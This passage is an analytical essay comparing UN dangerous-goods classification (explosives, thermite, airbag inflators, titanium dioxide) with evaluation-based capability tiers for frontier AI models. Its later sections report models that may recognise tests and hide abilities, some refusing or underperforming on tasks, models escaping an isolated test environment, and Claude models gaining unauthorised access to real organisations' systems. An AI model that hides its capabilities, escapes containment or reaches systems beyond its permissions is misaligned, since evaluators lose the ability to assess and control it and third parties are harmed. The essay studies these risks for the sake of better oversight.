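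Some of the discretion comes from loose wording. Under ICAO's air transport rules, a new mixture needs classification if the national authority considers it "significantly different" from those already classified, so countries may disagree about whether a product needs testing at all. In July 2026, Britain asked the UN Sub-Committee what "deemed safe" and "approval" mean in a special provision for fire-suppression devices. According to Myndigheten för civilt försvar, the working group on energetic materials answered that an approval should meet certain formal requirements and that an email is not enough.

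### Recognition in other countries

A French company with a French approval for a detonator can send the detonator to Britain by road without applying to HSE, because Britain accepts a classification from the authority of any party to ADR. The company must keep a copy of the original approval that clearly identifies the product. An American company with only a PHMSA approval would first need recognition from HSE or the authority of another ADR country.

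The French company would need PHMSA's agreement to ship to the United States. PHMSA may approve the detonator on the basis of the French approval, or acknowledge in writing that the French approval is acceptable for transport under the international codes. If PHMSA only acknowledges the French approval, copies of the approval and the acknowledgement must accompany every shipment. PHMSA may also rely on tests by disinterested third parties if examination by an approved American laboratory is impracticable.

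The Manual is less demanding, describing it as normal practice for an authority to give "due consideration" to another authority's test results or classification. The authority should therefore look at the evidence, but may still reach a different conclusion.

ADR's approach saves a lot of duplicate work, but one lenient or badly informed authority can let a product into all 55 countries. A company with a borderline product may also have some choice of where to apply. The American approach keeps a second check but involves more paperwork and delay. A reasonable middle course would be to accept foreign approvals by default but require the test report to be included, so that another authority could check the unusual cases.

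### After a refusal

The simplest response to a refusal is to supply what was missing. If some items did not go off in the bonfire, for example, the company may need to repeat the test with a longer fire. A company can also redesign the product or its packaging and apply again, because the changed version counts as a new product.

There can be good technical reasons to dispute a result. Cefic, the European chemical industry association, told the Sub-Committee in July 2026 that the standard detonators for certain tests are difficult or impossible to obtain in Europe. Commercial substitutes have different specifications, and they can contribute enough to the measured effect to make a substance look more dangerous than it is. The working group supported further research.

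If a company thinks PHMSA has made a mistake, Part 107 of 49 CFR gives it 20 days to ask for reconsideration. The request must state the alleged errors of fact or law. PHMSA considers new information only if the company could not reasonably have supplied it earlier, so a company with new test results will usually do better to file a new application. If reconsideration fails, the company has 30 days to appeal to the head of PHMSA and can then go to a federal appeals court.

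In Britain, HSE publishes guidance for applicants on how it handles contentious items. A company can also seek judicial review, but the judge would decide whether HSE acted lawfully, not which division fits the product best.

### Testing until a product passes

A company could also keep testing the same product and submit only the best result. Suppose each trial has a 30% chance of a bad outcome, and the product passes an examination only if all three of its trials are good. It would pass a single examination about 34% of the time. If the company commissioned three examinations, the chance of at least one pass would be about 72%. An authority that saw all nine trials would see at least one bad outcome about 96% of the time.

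The UN rules require an applicant for an explosives classification to provide the results of all relevant tests, so withholding a failed result would break the rules. But an authority cannot easily tell that a report is missing if it does not know the report exists. Section 173.56 requires a report of the examination behind the application and does not mention earlier examinations.

Other rules make repeated testing harder without preventing it. Because the United States requires an outside laboratory, at least one independent body knows about each official examination, although a company could take its product to another laboratory. HSE asks companies to keep unedited bonfire test film and warns that they may have to produce their records at any point in the product's life, but it does not keep those records itself. Cost is probably the strongest deterrent, since each attempt uses packages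 of explosive and time on a test range, but it deters a small company more than a large one.

PHMSA could largely solve this problem by requiring its approved laboratories to report every examination they begin, including those the customer abandons. Early development tests would still go unreported, which seems acceptable because manufacturers have to be able to learn from failures. HSE's sampling after approval is another useful safeguard, provided that HSE tests how the samples behave as well as checking that they match the paperwork.

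### Thermite

Thermite is a mixture of metal powder and metal oxide that burns at a very high temperature. Railway workers use it to weld rails, and other versions have military uses. Authorities have disagreed for years about whether to classify it as an explosive or a flammable solid.

The case for putting thermite in Class 1 starts with the definition of an explosive. An ordinary flammable solid needs outside oxygen to keep burning, but thermite contains its own oxidizer and can keep reacting without it. PHMSA's *Explanation of Classification of Thermite Mixtures* (2023) concludes that all thermite mixtures therefore meet the American definition of an explosive. PHMSA's *Thermite Research Report*, which summarizes work by the contractor Safety Management Services, agrees.

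The test results are less uniform. American research that began in 2018 found behaviour ranging from rapid burning to detonation, and early bonfire results pointed to Division 1.3 for some mixtures and 1.4 for others. The standard test for flammable solids was also poorly suited to these mixtures. It was not designed for mixtures that contain their own oxygen, and the results changed dramatically when the laboratory used a wider trough. Ineris' *Problematique de la classification au transport des thermites* (2025), a presentation by the French risk institute, also describes the standard tests as unsuitable for assessing the hazard.

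PHMSA has used its discretion to create an interim route for classifying thermite. A thermite mixture that passes test series 2 may be reclassified as Division 4.1, packing group II, if PHMSA agrees. Articles containing thermite do not qualify and must instead meet the separate limits for exclusion from Class 1.

Britain took a stricter line in HSE's *Manufacture, storage and carriage of thermites and thermite containing articles* (2024). HSE had found companies carrying thermite as a flammable solid or as non-dangerous goods when it met the criteria for Class 1. It told them to stop until an ADR authority had classified the products. Later that month, the British military regulator, DOSR, issued its own notice, *Thermite Classification for Transport and Storage* (2024).

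By July 2025 the UN working group generally recognised that traditional railway thermite would be better regulated outside Class 1. IHMM reports that several regulators favoured an approach combining definitions, intended use, experience and test results. The group also asked whether certain demining devices deserved special treatment because of their humanitarian value. That would be a large change, because a device's purpose does not affect how hazardous it is. A year later, the United States argued that the proposed Division 9.3 for low-hazard energetic articles should depend on tests and criteria, not on end use or the public interest.

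In July 2026, SAAMI presented further work on changing how the rules classify thermite. Germany acknowledged that many tests showed no explosive properties, which counts against placing thermite in Class 1, but it questioned some of the data. In its view, the data were incomplete and not transparent enough, the methods departed from the standard ones, and the results contained sources of error. It wanted to keep the test-based system until better data were available. The Sub-Committee left the matter for further work.

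Germany's demand for complete data is reasonable, especially since industry would gain from a milder class. Its objection to non-standard methods is weaker, because American and French researchers have found that the standard tests do not suit thermite. Keeping those tests would give authorities a common method, but the resulting classification might be wrong. It would be better for several laboratories to run the same modified test on the same mixtures and publish every result. France and Germany have already organised a comparison of this kind for other UN tests, and the working group supported it.

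### Thermal batteries and approval by analogy

A thermal battery is almost inactive until a pyrotechnic charge inside it melts the electrolyte. Authorities have not agreed on one way to classify this combination of battery and energetic substance. Britain offered three options for a common approach in July 2026. The working group supported harmonisation but did not choose one, so Britain will raise the subject again at a later session.

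The difficulty also arises with other articles that combine explosives with different hazards. Explosives always take precedence in the UN system, even when most of the danger comes from something else in the article. The working group acknowledged in 2025 that regulators without a suitable UN entry had to work from first principles, which could look inconsistent. But many authorities were comfortable with the existing rules and wanted to see real examples before any change. SAAMI withdrew its 2026 paper on these articles and plans to resubmit it with more information.

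Special provision 280 covers safety devices such as airbag inflators, which must meet criteria in the bonfire test. Manufacturers make many similar models, and an authority may approve one by analogy with another that has passed. The industry association COSTHA also proposed that the rules make clear that such an approval can replace a separate test report for the new model.

The Sub-Committee preferred to put an explanation in its *Guiding Principles*, a companion document to the Model Regulations. COSTHA drafted one, but in July 2026 the working group did not support it as written.

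Analogy is reasonable when two inflators differ only in a bracket or a connector, because the authority would learn almost nothing from another bonfire test, which would destroy several boxes. But small differences can accumulate. If model B resembles model A, C resembles B, and D resembles C, then D may be quite unlike A, the only one tested. COSTHA's proposal partly avoids this by requiring a comparison with a previously tested and approved type. HSE's published description of its analogy route refers only to a similar explosive "previously classified", which does not clearly rule out such a chain.

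An approval document also contains less information than a test report, so a foreign authority that receives only the approval cannot see how close the original result was to the limit. If the approval named the tested model, listed the differences and included the original report, it could reasonably replace a new test.

### Titanium dioxide in court

Companies can also challenge a classification that a government has written into law. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, plastics and many other products. The European Commission classified certain powders of it as a suspected human carcinogen by inhalation, with effect from October 2021. The classification followed an opinion from the EU chemicals agency's risk assessment committee. The committee relied mainly on a study in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing the dust.

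The dispute was about how full the rats' lungs had been. Extreme amounts of almost any dust can stop the lungs from clearing themselves, which makes tumours weaker evidence about the particular substance. To check for this, the committee used the density of the solid particles to convert the mass of dust in the lungs into a volume. But the particles in the study were tiny and stuck together in clumps, and the gaps inside made the clumps less dense than the solid, so the same mass took up more space. At half the density, for example, the dust would have filled twice the volume that the committee calculated.

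Manufacturers and suppliers sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the classification of titanium dioxide on 23 November 2022. It found that the committee had made a manifest error by ignoring how the clumps affected the volume. It also found that the classification didn't meet the requirement in EU law that a substance have an intrinsic property of causing cancer, because the suspected effect depended on breathing in enough particles of a certain size to overload the lungs.

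France and the Commission appealed. The Court of Justice dismissed both appeals on 1 August 2025, agreeing that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors when it assessed the study. The classification had stayed in force during the appeals, so companies had to label these powders for almost four years before the courts removed it.

The judges examined whether the committee had considered the evidence properly, not whether titanium dioxide causes cancer in people. The first question is narrower, and a court is better equipped to answer it. A new assessment with a corrected calculation could still support a classification, but it would also have to address the General Court's point about intrinsic properties.

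## What the precedent offers AI tiers triggered by evaluations

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have also sorted their products by the harm they could do. Before releasing a model, a developer evaluates whether it could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. The results help determine the model's tier, and each tier requires certain safeguards. Developers normally assign the tiers to their own models, so the system is closer to the one for batteries than the one for explosives.

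Writers on AI policy usually look to other industries for comparison. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) draws on nuclear power, aviation, shipping and space flight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses standards from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The comparisons below with explosives, batteries and toxic chemicals are inferences from reading the two sets of rules side by side and do not come from that literature.

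### How a model gets its tier

The process has four steps:

1. The developer describes a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.
2. It evaluates the model using automated tests, trials with human participants and attempts by experts to misuse it.
3. Its staff judge whether the model has crossed the threshold.
4. If they conclude that it has, the developer must have that tier's safeguards in place.

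Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a known type of weapon with potentially catastrophic effects. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. The safeguards for CB-1 include automatic filters that block dangerous conversations, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model.

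OpenAI's equivalent is "High" capability in a particular field, and Google DeepMind's is a "critical capability level". Companies with the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The framework should include measurable tiers, defined mainly by capabilities, with at least one that the model has not yet reached.

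The AI Act itself uses a simpler test, classifying a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Koessler and colleagues recommend such limits only as a first filter, because computing power is easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to risk. The composition limits for fertilizers are also easy to measure and a very imperfect guide to risk, but they can settle a product's class on their own.

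### Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The main reason is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

The evidence on Mythos 5.1 was mixed, as Anthropic describes in that model's own system card:

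| Evaluation | Result |
|---|---|
| Experts rate the model's help with a weapons scenario from 0 to 4 | Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The median from the biology experts was 2. |
| Teams of biologists and AI specialists have 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease | Graders could not reliably tell teams with plant disease specialists from teams without them. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. |
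| Anthropic's own science fellows try to design a dangerous agent | The plans were only marginally feasible. |

The crop exercise suggests that the model can make up for much of a team's missing expertise, but the other two suggest that it cannot yet replace a leading specialist. Testers found that it rarely had new ideas, and that it made errors of a factor of ten or more and presented guesses as figures. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 but still restricted access to biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 5.5 has the same restrictions as the publicly available version of Mythos 5.1.

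In November, Anthropic made the same decision about Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who reviews these system cards, quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

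Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but calls such decisions "a function of vibes" because Anthropic has not explained what higher number would have crossed the threshold. He expects someone will eventually get around the weaknesses that hold these models back, and is not convinced the method "will catch that day in advance".

The first of two problems is that small differences can add up along a chain of comparisons, as they can when authorities approve explosives by analogy. Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.1 with its predecessors. It also runs new tests on each model, which makes its chain safer, but without a fixed threshold, each increase might look too small to be decisive.

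The second problem is a sudden change, which a fixed mark might also miss. If a new tool or technique removed a model's main weakness a month after release, the release tests would be out of date, even if they had been accurate. Only further testing could reveal the change.

### Criteria without numbers

Before running the UN bonfire test, a manufacturer knows that a hole in the aluminium screen will put the product in Division 1.2 or higher. Anthropic, by contrast, writes that it cannot yet specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It now relies on written arguments about safety, and acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good argument.

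Anthropic's early policy had AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards, and the company expected tests to show clearly when a model needed the next level. By February 2026, it had found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. Its models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so those tests no longer supported a claim that the risk was low, but they did not prove that it was high either. A benchmark can become useless in this way within one of the UN's two-year amendment cycles.

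Explosives classification also involves judgement, such as whether a crater is "appreciably larger", but the UN confines it to particular questions. A developer could do the same by announcing in advance that it will presume a model has reached CB-2 if, say, half of the teams' plans score at least 6 out of 10 for feasibility. This threshold would be partly arbitrary, like the 180 mm limit for firework shells, but it would answer Mowshowitz's question.

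Developers can also change their thresholds far more easily than a chemical company can change a UN criterion. Anthropic revised its own CB-2 threshold in May 2026, as its models were approaching it. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the old wording covered models that could significantly help people seeking novel weapons, while the new wording covers only models that can substitute for scarce experts. He calls this a "strictly harder threshold to pass" and considers the policy weaker as a result. The new wording might be better targeted if expertise is the main obstacle, but he doubts that it is. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, though some of the changes were minor. SAAMI, by contrast, has to persuade a committee of governments to change the criteria for its members' ammunition.

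### Which version is the sample

A laboratory tests an explosive in the packaging it will travel in, but an AI model has no single equivalent form. Developers save "snapshots" during training, and some versions are "helpful-only", meaning they lack the usual safeguards.

Anthropic states in its summary of the Mythos 5.1 results that all the evaluations used the final snapshot. But in the detailed account, it says that the human testers generally used an earlier, helpful-only snapshot, because the ordinary model would have refused many requests. Only the automated tests for CB-2 clearly used the final snapshot.

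Testing without safeguards is sensible because it shows what the model could do if someone bypassed them. Testing an earlier snapshot is harder to judge. Anthropic considers the snapshot representative, and it may be, but the operators at Oppau also relied on earlier tests of a salt after changing how they made it. A developer could reduce this doubt by repeating a few of the human trials on the final version.

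Battery makers must retest a rechargeable design if its energy changes by more than 20%. AI has no agreed equivalent. More training, a new set of tools or more time on each problem could each justify a new test. A written list of such changes would be useful even without exact percentages.

### An estimate of 1.9 against a limit of 2

Anthropic has one threshold that includes a number, the threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined gain of 9-fold. Two years' progress in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

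For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling due to AI. In November, METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Mowshowitz cites this estimate in disputing Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

A repeat estimate could easily fall on the other side of the threshold, as with an LD50 just below a category limit. The estimate and the threshold may also measure different things. Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Even so, an estimate that could be as high as 3 is poor evidence that the true figure is below 2.

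EU chemicals law uses the measured LD50 without adjusting for this kind of uncertainty. That is tolerable when a mistake means the wrong hazard symbol on a drum, but the case for acting before the estimate reaches the limit is stronger when a mistake could be catastrophic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends thresholds with a margin of safety for this reason. With a margin of 25%, for example, Anthropic would have to act at 1.5.

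### When nobody can rule out the danger

An explosive without test results can go into Division 1.1 by default. AI developers have made similar decisions. An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI likewise treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

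These precautionary assignments are probably the closest match between the two systems. In both, the developer bears the burden of proof and can release a product while the evidence is incomplete. Anthropic still treats its newer models as CB-1 on this basis.

The default works less well for AI, where a provisional tier can become permanent because the tests that would replace it are slow and can be inconclusive. A fireworks company can usually replace its default with a test result within weeks. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn whether its models really help people do biology, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

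The other difference is that the Division 1.1 default applies to every company that skips the tests, while an AI developer's voluntary precautions bind only that developer. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that "we cannot rule it out" is a weak argument for imposing rules on everyone. A legal default would not depend on persuading competitors each time.

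### Safeguards as packaging

A detonator that is banned from all aircraft can be allowed on passenger aircraft if it is packaged well. Safeguards can similarly widen access to an AI model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users. Mythos is for organisations that apply for access to do beneficial work in those fields.

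Safeguards do not change the tier, however, because Anthropic's biology thresholds concern what the underlying model can do. The UN working group on batteries has chosen the same principle for its new hazard categories. The principle suits AI well because safeguards can fail. Someone may steal the model or find a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past the filters. A Group S classification means only that a package will contain an accident, whereas AI safeguards must withstand people who are trying to defeat them.

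The UN rule that treats a product in new packaging as a new product would still be useful. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August, after the model's release. Anthropic wanted fewer false alarms, and it continued to block areas such as virology and toxicology. The change may well have been right, since blocking harmless questions hinders users without improving safety. But a comparable change to a detonator's packaging would make it a new product under the UN rule, and the maker would need evidence that the new packaging still contained the hazard.

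### Who classifies and who checks

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks to study whether the model would speed up AI research. METR worked without payment and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved it. METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

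An American explosives laboratory works for the manufacturer, but it sends its report to PHMSA, which decides the classification. METR reported its findings to the company that was classifying its own model. Outside testing can add evidence when a company classifies its own model, but it does not make the classification independent.

Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of the company's own governance, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

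Other developers have promised less. Stelling and colleagues scored the written frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close a large part of the shortfall with methods already in use. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

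Laws that rely on these frameworks have the same weakness. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation, and vaguer frameworks are harder to violate.

Appeals would also need a different design. An explosives company can appeal against a refusal, but a developer that classifies its own model never receives one. The developer is more likely to choose a tier that is too mild than one that is too strict, so outsiders need a procedure for challenging its choice. Mowshowitz raised his objection to the research threshold in a newsletter. A regulator could require developers to answer such objections in writing, at least when they come with evidence from a recognised evaluator.

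### The case against the precedent

Unlike ammonium nitrate, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test. It could hide a dangerous ability or act more safely than it would in ordinary use. The UN Manual has no procedure for a sample that can mislead the laboratory. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful goals of its own, and lists as one limitation of that assessment that models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes.

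Even an honest result depends on who uses the model and with what tools. Anthropic's science fellows had to draw on their own expertise to get useful answers from Mythos 5.1. Some teams using Mythos 5.2 had trouble with the software around the model, which may have lowered their results for reasons unrelated to its abilities. Although a good result shows that a model can do a task, a bad one may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach. The Koenen test avoids this problem by specifying the tube, the heat and the size of the hole, but nobody can specify as completely what the cleverest future user of a model will do.

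There is also very little experience with which to calibrate AI thresholds. Poisoning cases can correct the rat test result for methanol, and the Enschede investigators could compare labels with an actual explosion. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries developed their safety practices by gradually learning from accidents. An AI catastrophe might be irreversible, so waiting for accidents to show where the thresholds belong could be disastrous.

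Finally, fixed tests could make matters worse. Developers could adjust a model to stay just below a published threshold, as a fireworks maker might keep a shell at 24% flash composition. The test would also cover only the dangers its designers had thought of, and most of the companies in the scoring study had almost no commitments to look for unknown risks. A clean result on a familiar test might then create unjustified confidence.

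### Replies to the objections

The test result's dependence on users and tools is the easiest of these problems to reduce. Explosives laboratories handle a similar problem by testing the most severe arrangement of the packages. The equivalent for AI is to remove the safeguards, recruit skilled users and give them good tools and enough time. Anthropic already does part of this. The result should come with a list of the test conditions, so that a significantly better tool triggers a new test. This would make a misleadingly low score less likely, though it would not find the cleverest possible use of a model.

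Models that recognise tests are a more serious problem. Testing a helpful-only version removes one source of low scores, but Anthropic found that even this version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic does not think this affected its conclusions. Evaluators who have reason to distrust a low score can follow the precedent's default, treating the model as untested and assigning it the more severe tier. But if the distrust became general, every new model would end up in the top tier and the tiers would no longer distinguish between models.

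Some UN limits, such as those on burning time, come from calculations rather than from accidents. AI also has a growing number of incidents that fall short of a catastrophe. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

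One company's disclosure thus led another to find incidents of its own, which is how accident reporting should work. In September, Anthropic also announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Such cases can improve tests of containment and misuse, but they help much less in deciding where to set CB-2. They also become public only if companies look for them and disclose them.

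Developers may tune their models to a test, but vague criteria do not remove this risk, because a company that wants a milder tier can choose a favourable argument under those criteria. Regulators could keep some test questions secret and require developers to report every evaluation, including abandoned ones.

### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds

Capability thresholds, like hazard classes, mostly leave out the likelihood of harm. Some researchers would prefer to start from risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given harm may be. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

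Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds for AI. A threshold requires a company to state how much risk it accepts, which makes it harder to change that level after seeing the results. It also leaves the company free to choose the safeguards that reduce risk most. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company under pressure to meet a limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Someone must also decide how to weigh possible deaths against the technology's benefits.

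The estimates greatly affect what a risk limit allows. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add no more than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a given attack. If 20 groups attempt it each year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model, the limit allows the model to raise each group's chance by 50%. With 200 groups, it allows only a 5% increase. Nobody knows the number of groups well enough to choose between these figures, so the same limit could permit a fairly helpful model or forbid one that barely helps.

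Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define the risk they consider acceptable, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding about a particular model. Raman and colleagues also regard capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

In the UN bonfire test, the laboratory measures a burning time rather than estimating how many people will stand near a burning lorry. Anyone can check the formula that links that time to radiant heat. AI developers have not published a comparable link between a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 and the chance of an attack. Until they do, regulators can check whether a company followed its procedure, but not whether it put the threshold in the right place.
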